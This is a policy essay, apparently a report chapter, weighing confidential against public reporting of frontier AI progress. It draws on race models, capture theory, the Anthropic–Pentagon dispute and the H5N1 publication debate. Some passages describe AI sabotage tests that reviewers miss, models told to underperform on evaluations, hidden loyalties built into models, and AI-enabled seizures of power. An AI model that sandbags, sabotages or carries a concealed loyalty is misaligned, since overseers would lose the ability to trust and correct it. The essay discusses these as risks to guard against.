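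When both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to work out how much safety the other team would give up to win. The weaker team's payoff from letting the leader win is 1 − *e* times the leader's safety level, so it has no reason to win with less safety than that. The leader therefore stays in front by choosing a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by *e*. This lets a leader be completely safe if it is far ahead, but forces it to give up nearly all its precautions if it is barely ahead.

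In one example, two bitter rivals (*e* = 1, µ = 2) have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2. If neither team knows either capability, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own, they choose safety levels of 0.8 and 0.6, and the stronger team wins with a 20% chance of disaster. If both know both capabilities, the gap of only 0.4 leads the winner to choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.4 instead, full information would reduce the risk to zero. The risk would stay at 20% if each team knew only its own capability, because the stronger team couldn't see that it had little to fear.

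Publication can therefore push risk either way for a particular pair. Averaging over all possible pairs gives the overall risk:

| What the two teams know | Chance of disaster | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 1, µ = 10 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/2*e*, or 0 if µ ≥ 2*e* | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Own capability only | (1 + *e*)²/3µ² if µ ≥ 1 + *e*; otherwise 1 − 2µ/3(1 + *e*) | 33% | 1.3% | 56% |
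| Both capabilities | *e*/µ − *e*²/3µ² if µ ≥ *e*; otherwise 1 − µ/3*e* | 42% | 9.7% | 42% |

The µ = 10 column shows most clearly how publication can increase risk. Without publication, only teams with capability below 2 cut safety, and such a team wins only if its rival is also below 2, which happens 4% of the time. With publication, the danger arises whenever the teams' capabilities are within 1 of each other, which happens 19% of the time. In the last column, publication is safer. Cutting safety gives a team a larger advantage there, so even the strongest team takes some risk when it can't see its rival's capability, whereas a team that can see it leads by more than 0.5 has no need to.

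Ignorance is the safest condition in every case. Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in a 2011 paper for the risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody cause it, and Armstrong and colleagues present their result as an example. But no reporting law can bring about the ignorance in the first row. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could describe AI researchers as effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Today's developers test their models constantly, so a legislature is choosing between the second row and the third.

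### When a small lead doesn't decide the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let luck play a part. A team's chance of winning becomes

**1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))**

where the lead is its score minus its rival's and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 88% of the time if *m* is 10, but only 60% of the time if *m* is 2. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

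With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. Below that, secrecy is more dangerous. A lower *m* gives luck a larger role, so well-informed rivals with nearly equal capabilities no longer cut safety for a tiny advantage that could otherwise decide the race. Under secrecy, much of the risk comes from weak teams that are guessing about their rivals. Luck changes their chances of winning much less, so they keep taking risks.

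The race argument for confidentiality therefore holds only if the race is hostile and small leads decide it. Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Several developers have traded the lead in recent years and none has kept it, which suggests that *m* is fairly low. Automated research could raise *m* if a company a few months ahead could use its models to widen its lead before others caught up. Publication would then become more dangerous as the figures in Alder's report became more alarming.

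History offers examples of both effects. In October 1957 the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and the United States, which had given speed a low priority, hurried its own into orbit four months later. Nikita Khrushchev also boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead and might have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959. The United States built up its own force quickly. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40, and by 1965 the United States had more than a thousand.

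Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the missile race as a case of private information, in which secrecy made one side overestimate the other. But the Soviets also published a false claim that nobody could check, and accurate figures might have prevented much of the build-up. A company's unverified boast about its "automated researcher" could have the same effect on its competitors, whether or not the law keeps the real numbers secret.

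### Restraint needs some visibility

Both models describe a single race in which everyone chooses once, but companies compete for years and can respond to their rivals' choices. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several other companies soon voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms could keep to a slower pace without a government forcing them.

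In their model, each of two firms chooses how fast to develop AI, and safety research advances at a fixed fraction, *g*, of top speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Neither speeds up, because the other would notice and do the same. If a firm can hide its progress for a time *L*, it can build a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*) before the other reacts. For example, if *g* is one half and the firm hides its progress for six months, its lead equals three months of research at top speed.

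When the risk of disaster is low, the firms can't sustain restraint, however short the delay. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain it even if the delay is long. At risk levels in between, they can sustain it only if the delay is shorter than some limit. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through independent evaluators working inside the firms.

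Rivals learn nothing from a confidential filing, which is a serious problem for the case for secrecy. Alder's competitors can't match its pace if only the Commerce Department knows how fast Alder is moving. Even Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to reach an agreement. A regulator could solve part of the problem by announcing only whether every company was keeping to an agreed limit. Competitors would then learn about a breach without learning how anyone's research worked.

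Governments might need the same reassurance about each other. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, discuss a world in which countries hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. One of their main concerns is that this arrangement would be stable only if each country could see much of what the others were doing. A country that sees nothing might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

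### How rivals react to news

Researchers have produced more theory than evidence about what competitors do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player one and a half steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

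The predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance failed. Players facing a 90% maximum took unsafe moves about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their risk appetite did not predict their choices. Looking again at the data from 338 players, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe move after seeing their opponent do so. Being behind seemed to matter too, but that result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. All the groups competed under the same rules, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the players' progress would have made them more careful.

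Real companies do respond to hints about their rivals. OpenAI's staff, for example, started work on the fluid equations after hearing a rumour, though there is no sign that the company skimped on safety. The episode also shows how little secrecy there is to protect, since researchers change employers and rivals test every new model as soon as it is on sale. An official report would mostly bring the news out sooner, although in Alder's case it would be more than five months sooner.

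Even a short summary with no technical content, which some people argue would give rivals very little, might prompt them to work faster. Ding (2026) explains why in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. In his model, a laboratory finds solid evidence that its AI can do something dangerous and decides whether to warn the people who could defend against it. The warning includes no other information, but advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a rival concludes that the laboratory is probably ahead and may speed up its own research.

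The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose if a warning prompts a rival to speed up, so they publish warnings less often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with dangerous findings publish a warning, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Ding then adds a confidential channel that reaches fewer defenders than publication does. The rival now speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and nearly a third of each group reports its findings, either publicly or confidentially. Warnings reduce the risk of an accident by more than six times as much as they did without the channel.

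Those laboratories can choose whether to publish. If the law required them to publish every dangerous finding, the rival in this example would speed up every time, and the added danger would outweigh the benefit to defenders. By Ding's numbers, mandatory publication would raise the chance of an accident by 0.2 percentage points, while reporting every finding confidentially to defenders would lower it by 0.4 points.

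Ding chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so their exact size means little. It matters more that the confidential channel works in his model because the people who receive the warning act on it. If a regulator files the report and tells nobody, the secrecy has no offsetting benefit. Ding also finds that when laboratories get no outside reward for warning the public, their voluntary warnings reduce accident risk even though rivals speed up. A government that required confidential reports would therefore be unwise to discourage companies from also warning the public.

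### Details that help attackers

The race models mostly concern news that a company is ahead. Publishing how it got ahead could do more damage, because it could make rivals more capable. Suppose the weaker of the two bitter rivals reads about the leader's training method and raises its capability from 0.4 to 1.2. If both sides know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly find that a country lagging in a moderately hostile race won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader, and a published method would help it catch up.

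In a 2017 article on openness in AI, Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and goals was probably good. He thought that openness about source code and scientific methods, and possibly about capabilities, could make competition so close that no developer could take a precaution that caused delay without falling behind. His uncertainty about capabilities matters here because most of Alder's figures describe what its models can do and how it uses them, not how it built them.

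In his earlier typology of information hazards, some information is dangerous because of its detail, such as a working recipe for a pathogen. Sometimes the idea alone is enough, because people try harder once they know that something is possible. And sometimes publication draws attention to facts that were already available. A summary that leaves out the technical content removes the first danger, but it doesn't help if the danger is the news that AI can now run a research programme, or that a particular company has a model worth stealing.

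Security researchers have long argued that flaws should be published because defenders can fix only what they know about. In a 2020 paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined whether that argument applies to AI research. They asked whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they could use it, and whether defenders had a fix they could spread quickly. A software vendor can send a patch to millions of machines, but many harms from AI have no equivalent fix, such as those that rely on people's tendency to believe convincing fakes.

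By this test, different parts of a progress report should be treated differently. If an internal model finds a flaw in banking software, the bank needs the details at once, and everyone else can wait until the flaw is patched. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview, announcing the danger publicly while giving details of unpatched flaws to the people who could fix them. A method that makes AI research much faster can't be patched, so publishing it would help competitors and foreign programmes while giving defenders little. The percentage of experiments that AI chose is almost useless to an attacker and helps defenders little, except as a warning of how long they have to prepare.

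Foreign intelligence services might already have the information, in which case secrecy would mainly keep it from the public. They are more likely to have a broad fact, such as Alder's degree of automation, than a complete training method. Sending the method to a government would also create another copy to steal, so a regulator should collect it only if officials have a definite use for it.

### Whose loss is a lost trade secret?

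*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security and trade secrets among the interests that people often set against transparency. The two deserve separate treatment because a stolen weapon design can hurt anybody, while the harm from a lost trade secret falls mostly on its owner. Customers may even benefit if a competitor learns the technique and sells a cheaper model.

The public still has a reason to care, because a company that spends heavily on an experiment will do less of that work if its rivals can read the result for free. This property argument, that publication leaves companies with too little reason to do research, is in tension with the race argument that publication makes research go too fast. Both could be true over different periods, with rivals hurrying to copy this year's discovery and investors funding fewer discoveries later. Someone who thinks AI research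 is already moving too quickly might not mind the drop in funding.

Publishing also raises a question of fairness, because the companies with the most to reveal would lose the most, while a foreign rival would benefit without having to publish anything itself. According to Charnock and colleagues, a public report could expose, for example, a large training run months before release, the points in the training process where a company uses AI, or a use for its models that no competitor has thought of.

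Much of this value fades with time. Charnock and colleagues would let a company tell regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones and publish the information after a short delay. They also note that companies already disclose much about internal use when it suits them. OpenAI has said that its researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power. Both companies have also published their training-loss curves, which Kaplan says developers rarely share.

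These disclosures weaken any claim that the headline figures must stay secret, though they don't prove that publication is harmless. Each company chose the date, the measures and the level of detail, and Anthropic released its loss curve only after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that had to publish alone, under a legal deadline, would be worse off. Requiring every large developer to publish the same few figures on the same day would remove some of that disadvantage, at least among companies subject to the law.

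The property argument is much stronger for the evidence behind the figures, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's October assessment. A regulator under a duty of secrecy could still have seen that material.

Companies can also stretch the idea of a trade secret to cover facts that are merely embarrassing. For example, it might embarrass Alder to reveal that its reviewers spend three minutes on each change, but a competitor would be worse off for copying that practice. Charnock and colleagues admit that some facts about internal use could damage a company's reputation however carefully it summarises them. They reasonably treat this as a drawback of disclosure, but it is a much weaker reason for legal secrecy than protecting a training method worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

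### Do companies speak more frankly in private?

METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of how confidentiality can help outside reviewers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers saw a draft of one of the company's internal reviews. Anthropic's argument relied on its own tests of AI research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration, and an outsider with only the published report could not have checked that evidence.

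A company may not be this frank with a government. METR can't stop Anthropic from selling a model, but the Commerce Department did in June. Confidentiality protects a company from competitors and journalists, but it may fear the department's officials most, so its lawyers might draft a confidential report almost as cautiously as a press release.

The effect of confidentiality also depends on what the law requires Alder to report. If Alder must say whether its research is under control, it might answer more honestly in private. But if it must report how many planted sabotage attempts it caught, the answer is 13 out of 20 in either setting, unless Alder is willing to lie. Alder also decides how hard to make the test, though. If the result were going to be published, its managers would have good reason to plant sabotage that was easy to find, and then neither the public nor the regulator would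 learn how weak the reviews had become. A confidential report reduces that temptation but doesn't remove it, because a low score could still lead to an inspection.

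## What is lost when only the government is told?

Suppose Alder truthfully tells its regulator that it caught only 13 of 20 planted sabotage attempts in June. An official accepts the company's explanation, that the attempts were harder to spot than before, and files the report. If the explanation is wrong, no outside scientist gets a chance to notice, and no voter or legislator knows that the official had a decision to make.

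Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this objection in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They disagreed about SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom had just vetoed, but agreed that people can't debate AI policy without knowing what companies are building. A badly informed public might support harmful laws, or do nothing when it needed to act. They also feared that only the companies and a few senior officials would know about a system that could change the world, an imbalance of power they called "fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government".

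Under one proposal, a developer would tell the public when it first saw a major new capability in a model, but not how it achieved that capability. The AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would also publish their safety cases, meaning their arguments that a model won't cause a catastrophe, with sensitive parts removed. No regulator would have to approve the safety cases.

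Each company's own safety plan would define what counted as a major capability, so a company with a vague plan might never have to announce anything. Leaving out the company's name would also offer little protection in such a small industry.

### Fewer people to catch mistakes

Kokotajlo went further in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which he posted in April 2025. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected a company that built AGI to keep it secret for months, leaving a few dozen people to work out whether the system was trustworthy. He proposed giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the company was using internally. He guessed that this and his other measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

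The range is very rough, but no government office would come close to those numbers. The Institute for Progress, which published the report by Fist and colleagues, wants CAISI to have 184 staff, who would have many other duties.

When a company publishes its research, outsiders can find mistakes in it. In 2022, Google DeepMind published a study of how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Two years later, researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that one of the study's three estimates didn't fit the data. That estimate's margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 experiments, while DeepMind had probably run fewer than 500. If DeepMind had made the same mistake in a confidential filing, a regulator would have had to find it without outside help.

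The researchers could find that mistake only because DeepMind had published enough detail. If Alder published only that AI chose 85% of its experiments, nobody could check the figure without seeing its logs. A public summary therefore helps science much less than access to the evidence would.

Even vetted outsiders can share little of what they see. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post by someone who had just spent months on a public assessment of AI risk, complains that evaluators such as METR must justify in advance each item they want to publish. This makes it hard for other scientists to check either the evaluators' work or the company's.

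### Regulators who depend on the companies

A regulator that comes to serve the industry it oversees has suffered what economists call capture. In a 1991 paper, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed how private information makes capture possible. In their model, a regulator learns something about a firm that the legislature can't see, and can pass it on or keep quiet. The regulator's silence is worth an amount *D* to the firm. The firm can return the favour, for example with the prospect of a well-paid job, but favours are an inefficient way to pay people, so each dollar of benefit to the regulator costs the firm 1 + *λ* dollars. The firm can afford to buy silence unless the regulator's reward for speaking up is at least

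***D* / (1 + *λ*)**

For example, if the sabotage results would lead to a delay that costs Alder $50 million, and the company must spend ten dollars to give an official one dollar of benefit, the reward would have to be $5 million. No government pays its inspectors anything like that. If the results are already public, the company has no reason to pay the regulator to keep quiet about them.

Companies can capture their regulators without anyone being corrupt. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes officials who need technical advice but may not share the reports. The only experts with current knowledge work for the companies the officials regulate. If officials could show the reports to academics and rival companies, the rivals would readily point out a competitor's recklessness. But all the companies might still oppose rules that would bind the whole industry.

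Secrecy also makes it hard to recognise a regulator that is too harsh. If the regulator ordered Alder to stop using its June model and Alder complained that the order was political punishment, the public couldn't tell whether the regulator was biased or responding sensibly to the sabotage results. According to the plan, judges would have the same difficulty. The White House's unpublished review framework and the US government's closed reviews of virus research have already raised suspicions of bias.

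Fist and colleagues think a government can't manage the pace of AI research unless both political parties, industry, the press and the public trust the authority in charge. A regulator will struggle to earn that trust if nobody can see its record.

### When the president knows first

In his AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo argues that telling the president could worsen the problem of a company with too much secret power, and that even company leaders who wanted power for themselves would choose to tell him. If they didn't, a whistleblower could alarm him into shutting the project down. If they told him first and persuaded him that secrecy would keep the technology from China, he would see a whistleblower as a traitor. He wouldn't have the expertise to judge the company's safety case, and he would hesitate to consult many outsiders because any of them might leak.

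Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is an AI system that doesn't have the goals its makers intended, overseen by a small group that believes it does. If the group were right about the system, its members would hold unprecedented power, and even well-meaning people might misuse that power to avoid answering for their earlier reckless decisions.

Kokotajlo once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race between developers. He now thinks they are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China will find out anyway. He compares this to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. The argument is fair for foreign governments but weaker for American competitors, which have no spy agency to bring them Alder's methods. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in his conclusions and is even less sure of his specific proposals.

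*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) explains how a secret lead could turn into a seizure of power. Today even a dictator needs soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to obey. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. A company's chief executive could also have AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations and eventually to military systems.

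A small group could gain a lot of power before anyone noticed. Company leaders could tell a model to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated it. A head of state could demand unrestricted access to the best model on grounds of national security, then use it to plan political strategy, spread disinformation and find gaps in the constitutional limits on his power.

These scenarios assume AI far more capable than today's, and they show what might be possible, not how likely it is. Still, they reveal a weakness in confidential reporting. If a company's chief executive plans to seize power, a report to the executive branch helps because somebody outside the company knows what its models can do. But it gives no protection against a president with the same plan, who also learns from the report which company to approach.

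A president could also react less drastically. *What AI companies should do*, another forum post, suggests that better-informed officials might merge the companies into a national programme to advance AI faster. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting harmful rule as high under such a programme and medium if private companies continue with light regulation, but they regard both paths as unacceptably dangerous.

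### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Within one year, the US government has been Anthropic's customer, regulator and opponent in court. In 2024, the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's contracts prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept such a term and the company refused on February 26.

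Trump and Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from dealing with it at all, even on business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and calls the government's supporting record "slim".

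The Pentagon's case relied largely on a memorandum by Emil Michael, the official whom the White House later asked to design its incident-reporting process. He cited Anthropic's refusal, its ability to change Claude's safeguards and weights, and an executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the point about the executive's questions was a misunderstanding. A candid safety report might well disclose both that ability and such questions, since it would explain how the company can alter a model and which uses have worried it.

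Courts have split over whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside one designation. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it and had no articulable basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader law. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the government's demands and risking designation.

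On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The government's position also has an accountability argument behind it, since voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology is a risk even if it means no harm.

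The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon happened largely in public, so judges and everyone else could compare the Pentagon's reasons with its evidence. If the evidence had come from a secret filing, Anthropic could still have sued, but outsiders would have found it much harder to judge who was right. The dispute was about a contract, so it doesn't prove that officials would misuse a confidential research report. But other developers have seen that a frank answer to one department can become evidence for another, so a reporting law should bar purchasing officials from seeing the reports.

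### The case for telling the government nothing

A libertarian might conclude from this dispute that the government shouldn't get the reports at all. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to develop new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. On that view, Alder has no duty to report research that hasn't injured anyone. Whatever their legal purpose, the reports would also give officials the knowledge they need to control the company.

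The courts wouldn't do much to limit the government's demands for information. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's power to make companies file reports, even if its only motive was "official curiosity". Congress would have to set the limits by listing the questions officials may ask and restricting what they may do with the answers.

Most libertarians also accept that people may not impose serious dangers on others without their consent. Hugging Face, for example, never agreed to take part in OpenAI's hacking test. Libertarians would usually rather let victims sue afterwards than have the state supervise everyone in advance. But victims can sue only if they can find out what happened, and they can recover only what the company can pay, which would be far too little after a catastrophe.

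A law could partly satisfy libertarians by requiring companies to keep records but hand them over only after an incident or under a court order. That would help investigators but give no early warning. If reporting is compulsory, people who distrust the state have good reason to prefer public reports to confidential ones, because citizens then learn everything that officials do.

### Does publication improve conduct?

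Publication might also make companies behave better, because customers, investors, workers and neighbours can respond to what they read. Researchers have tested this in other industries for decades, with mixed results.

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. James Hamilton found in a 1995 study that when the first figures came out in 1989, the publicly traded companies on the list lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut emissions more than others in their industries. By the end of the 1990s, reported releases had dropped by almost half.

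Publication doesn't account for the whole drop. The reporting duty began everywhere at once, so researchers had no similar factories without it for comparison. Congress also tightened the pollution laws in 1990. Some of the reported improvement wasn't real. A factory that uses less than a set amount of a chemical doesn't have to report it, so its remaining releases drop out of the figures. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that this could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that the readings didn't always reflect the large cuts companies reported.

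Restaurant hygiene grades once looked like a clearer success. Los Angeles County began issuing A, B and C cards for restaurant windows in 1998, and its cities made them compulsory at different times. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used those differences in timing to study the cards' effects in a 2003 paper. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, and restaurants with an A took in about 6% more money. Inspectors might have become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%.

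Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader overturned that last result in 2019, when they repeated the analysis with better data. They found that California's largest recorded salmonella outbreak had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. It fell just as much in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. In an earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections, Ho had found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A, and that a New York restaurant's grade poorly predicted the result of its next inspection. He later became a senior adviser to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommends combining public disclosure with independent checks.

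Two other studies provide better evidence for publication:

- Drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts already had to report violations to the state. From 1998, the larger ones also had to mail every customer a yearly report on water quality. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared 517 suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and estimated that the mailings cut the larger suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%.
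- In 2009, the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a set amount. Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and just below the cut-off. He found that one press release improved safety at neighbouring workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have.

The water study is closest to the choice legislators face, because the regulator already had the information and the companies still behaved better once their customers also got it.

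### From factories to AI developers

These effects are averages over hundreds or thousands of workplaces, so they can't be used to predict how five or six AI companies would react. Disclosure might also draw the wrong reaction from its audience. Investors don't favor a factory for releasing more poison, but they could easily see Alder's 85% as a reason to buy shares.

Publication is more likely to help with figures that look bad to everyone, such as three-minute reviews or missed sabotage. But Alder could manipulate those figures too. The factories' on-paper reductions and San Diego's A grades suggest that both companies and inspectors would find ways to improve the published numbers, so an independent examiner would have to set the test and choose which reviews to sample.

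Employees may be the most important audience. Johnson thinks employers improved safety mainly because they feared how their own workers would react. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI research, according to Fist and colleagues. Skilled researchers are scarce and can move to a competitor, so a company might care more about what they think of its safeguards than about what its customers think. Many employees may not know their own company's figures, let alone other companies'.

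### Telling more people without telling everyone

Supporters of confidential reporting can answer many of these objections without publishing everything. Each remedy solves a different part of the problem:

| | Can outside scientists check the claims? | Can the public judge the regulator? | Does it make capture harder? | Does it limit misuse by the president? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public totals for the industry | No | Slightly | Slightly | No |
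| Publication after a delay | Yes, if the evidence comes out too | Yes, but late | Yes | Only by deterrence |
| Several recipients | Only those with access | No | Yes | Yes, if some are independent of him |
| Access for legislators | No | Through their representatives | Yes | Yes, if every major party has access |

Public totals would be more useful if the regulator also published its own actions, such as how many reports it questioned and how many inspections followed. This would reveal almost nothing about any company's methods, and it would let people ask why a regulator that received 20 reports had questioned none of them.

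Delaying publication by a year or two would remove most of the commercial value of Alder's figures, and officials would know that people would eventually read what they had ignored. But delayed publication would do the least to prevent the most serious danger, a president exploiting a secret lead, because he might need only a few months. The law would also have to stop him from extending the delay.

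Extra recipients make regulatory capture harder because, in Laffont and Tirole's model, a company would have to buy the silence of each of them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's Forethought report recommends that sensitive information go to a significant number of the company's employees, executive-branch officials, legislators and expert bodies such as independent auditors, with redacted versions for the public. State regulators would be especially useful recipients because the president can't dismiss them.

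Sharing reports with more readers also leads to more leaks. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* guesses that about 67% of advances in AI algorithms would leak if companies published nearly all their research, and 47% if only redacted reports, finished models and researchers could leave a secure site. The plan describes these figures as very rough and notes that they don't come from security experts. A quarterly report that leaves out the algorithms would put far less at risk than either arrangement.

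The Forethought report proposes including several legislators from every major party among the recipients, so that the president's allies couldn't keep the information to themselves. Legislators would also need help to understand it. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret NSA surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't fully evaluate the programme because the secrecy rules prevented him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. The public didn't learn of it until December 2005. A reporting law should let legislators bring technical staff to briefings, because otherwise they may share responsibility for research they can't judge.

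## What did reporting rules for dangerous biology research achieve?

Since 2012, biologists who make viruses more dangerous to study them have had to tell the US government about some of that work. This is the closest precedent for reporting AI research, because officials must judge unpublished science that could help an attacker and decide who else may see it. Between 2017 and 2024, the highest level of review changed or stopped all four projects that reached it. The rules probably missed many other projects, and the public learned little about how officials decided.

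### The bird flu papers of 2011

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Two laboratories tested this with money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do.

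Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison combined part of H5N1 with the 2009 pandemic flu virus, and the hybrid also became airborne. According to *A Plea for Caution*, Kawaoka's virus killed none of the ferrets, while Fouchier's was highly efficient at killing them. Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a remark *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes from press coverage.

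Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, whether the journals should publish the papers. The board had no power to stop publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the likely benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse.

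The editors agreed to consider this if the government found a way to give the full results to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

The government never met the editors' condition. Officials were still looking for a secure way to share the details when the board met again in March, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). Export law was a large part of the problem. Anyone may send published science abroad, but export controls apply to details withheld for security reasons. CTV News reported that these controls would have made it impossible to share the missing data. One board member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to stick to its first advice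 but had concluded this wasn't feasible.

The board also had new evidence. The scientists had presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting in February, which favoured publishing both papers in full. Fouchier's airborne virus turned out to kill ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. Field data suggested that knowing the mutations could help health agencies watch for them in wild viruses. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) also raises the concern that other countries would see the United States as hiding information they needed to prepare for a pandemic.

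After a two-day closed meeting that included a classified briefing, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The six dissenters thought somebody could soon misuse his results. They also doubted the promised benefit, because health agencies could not spot a dangerous mutation in real time.

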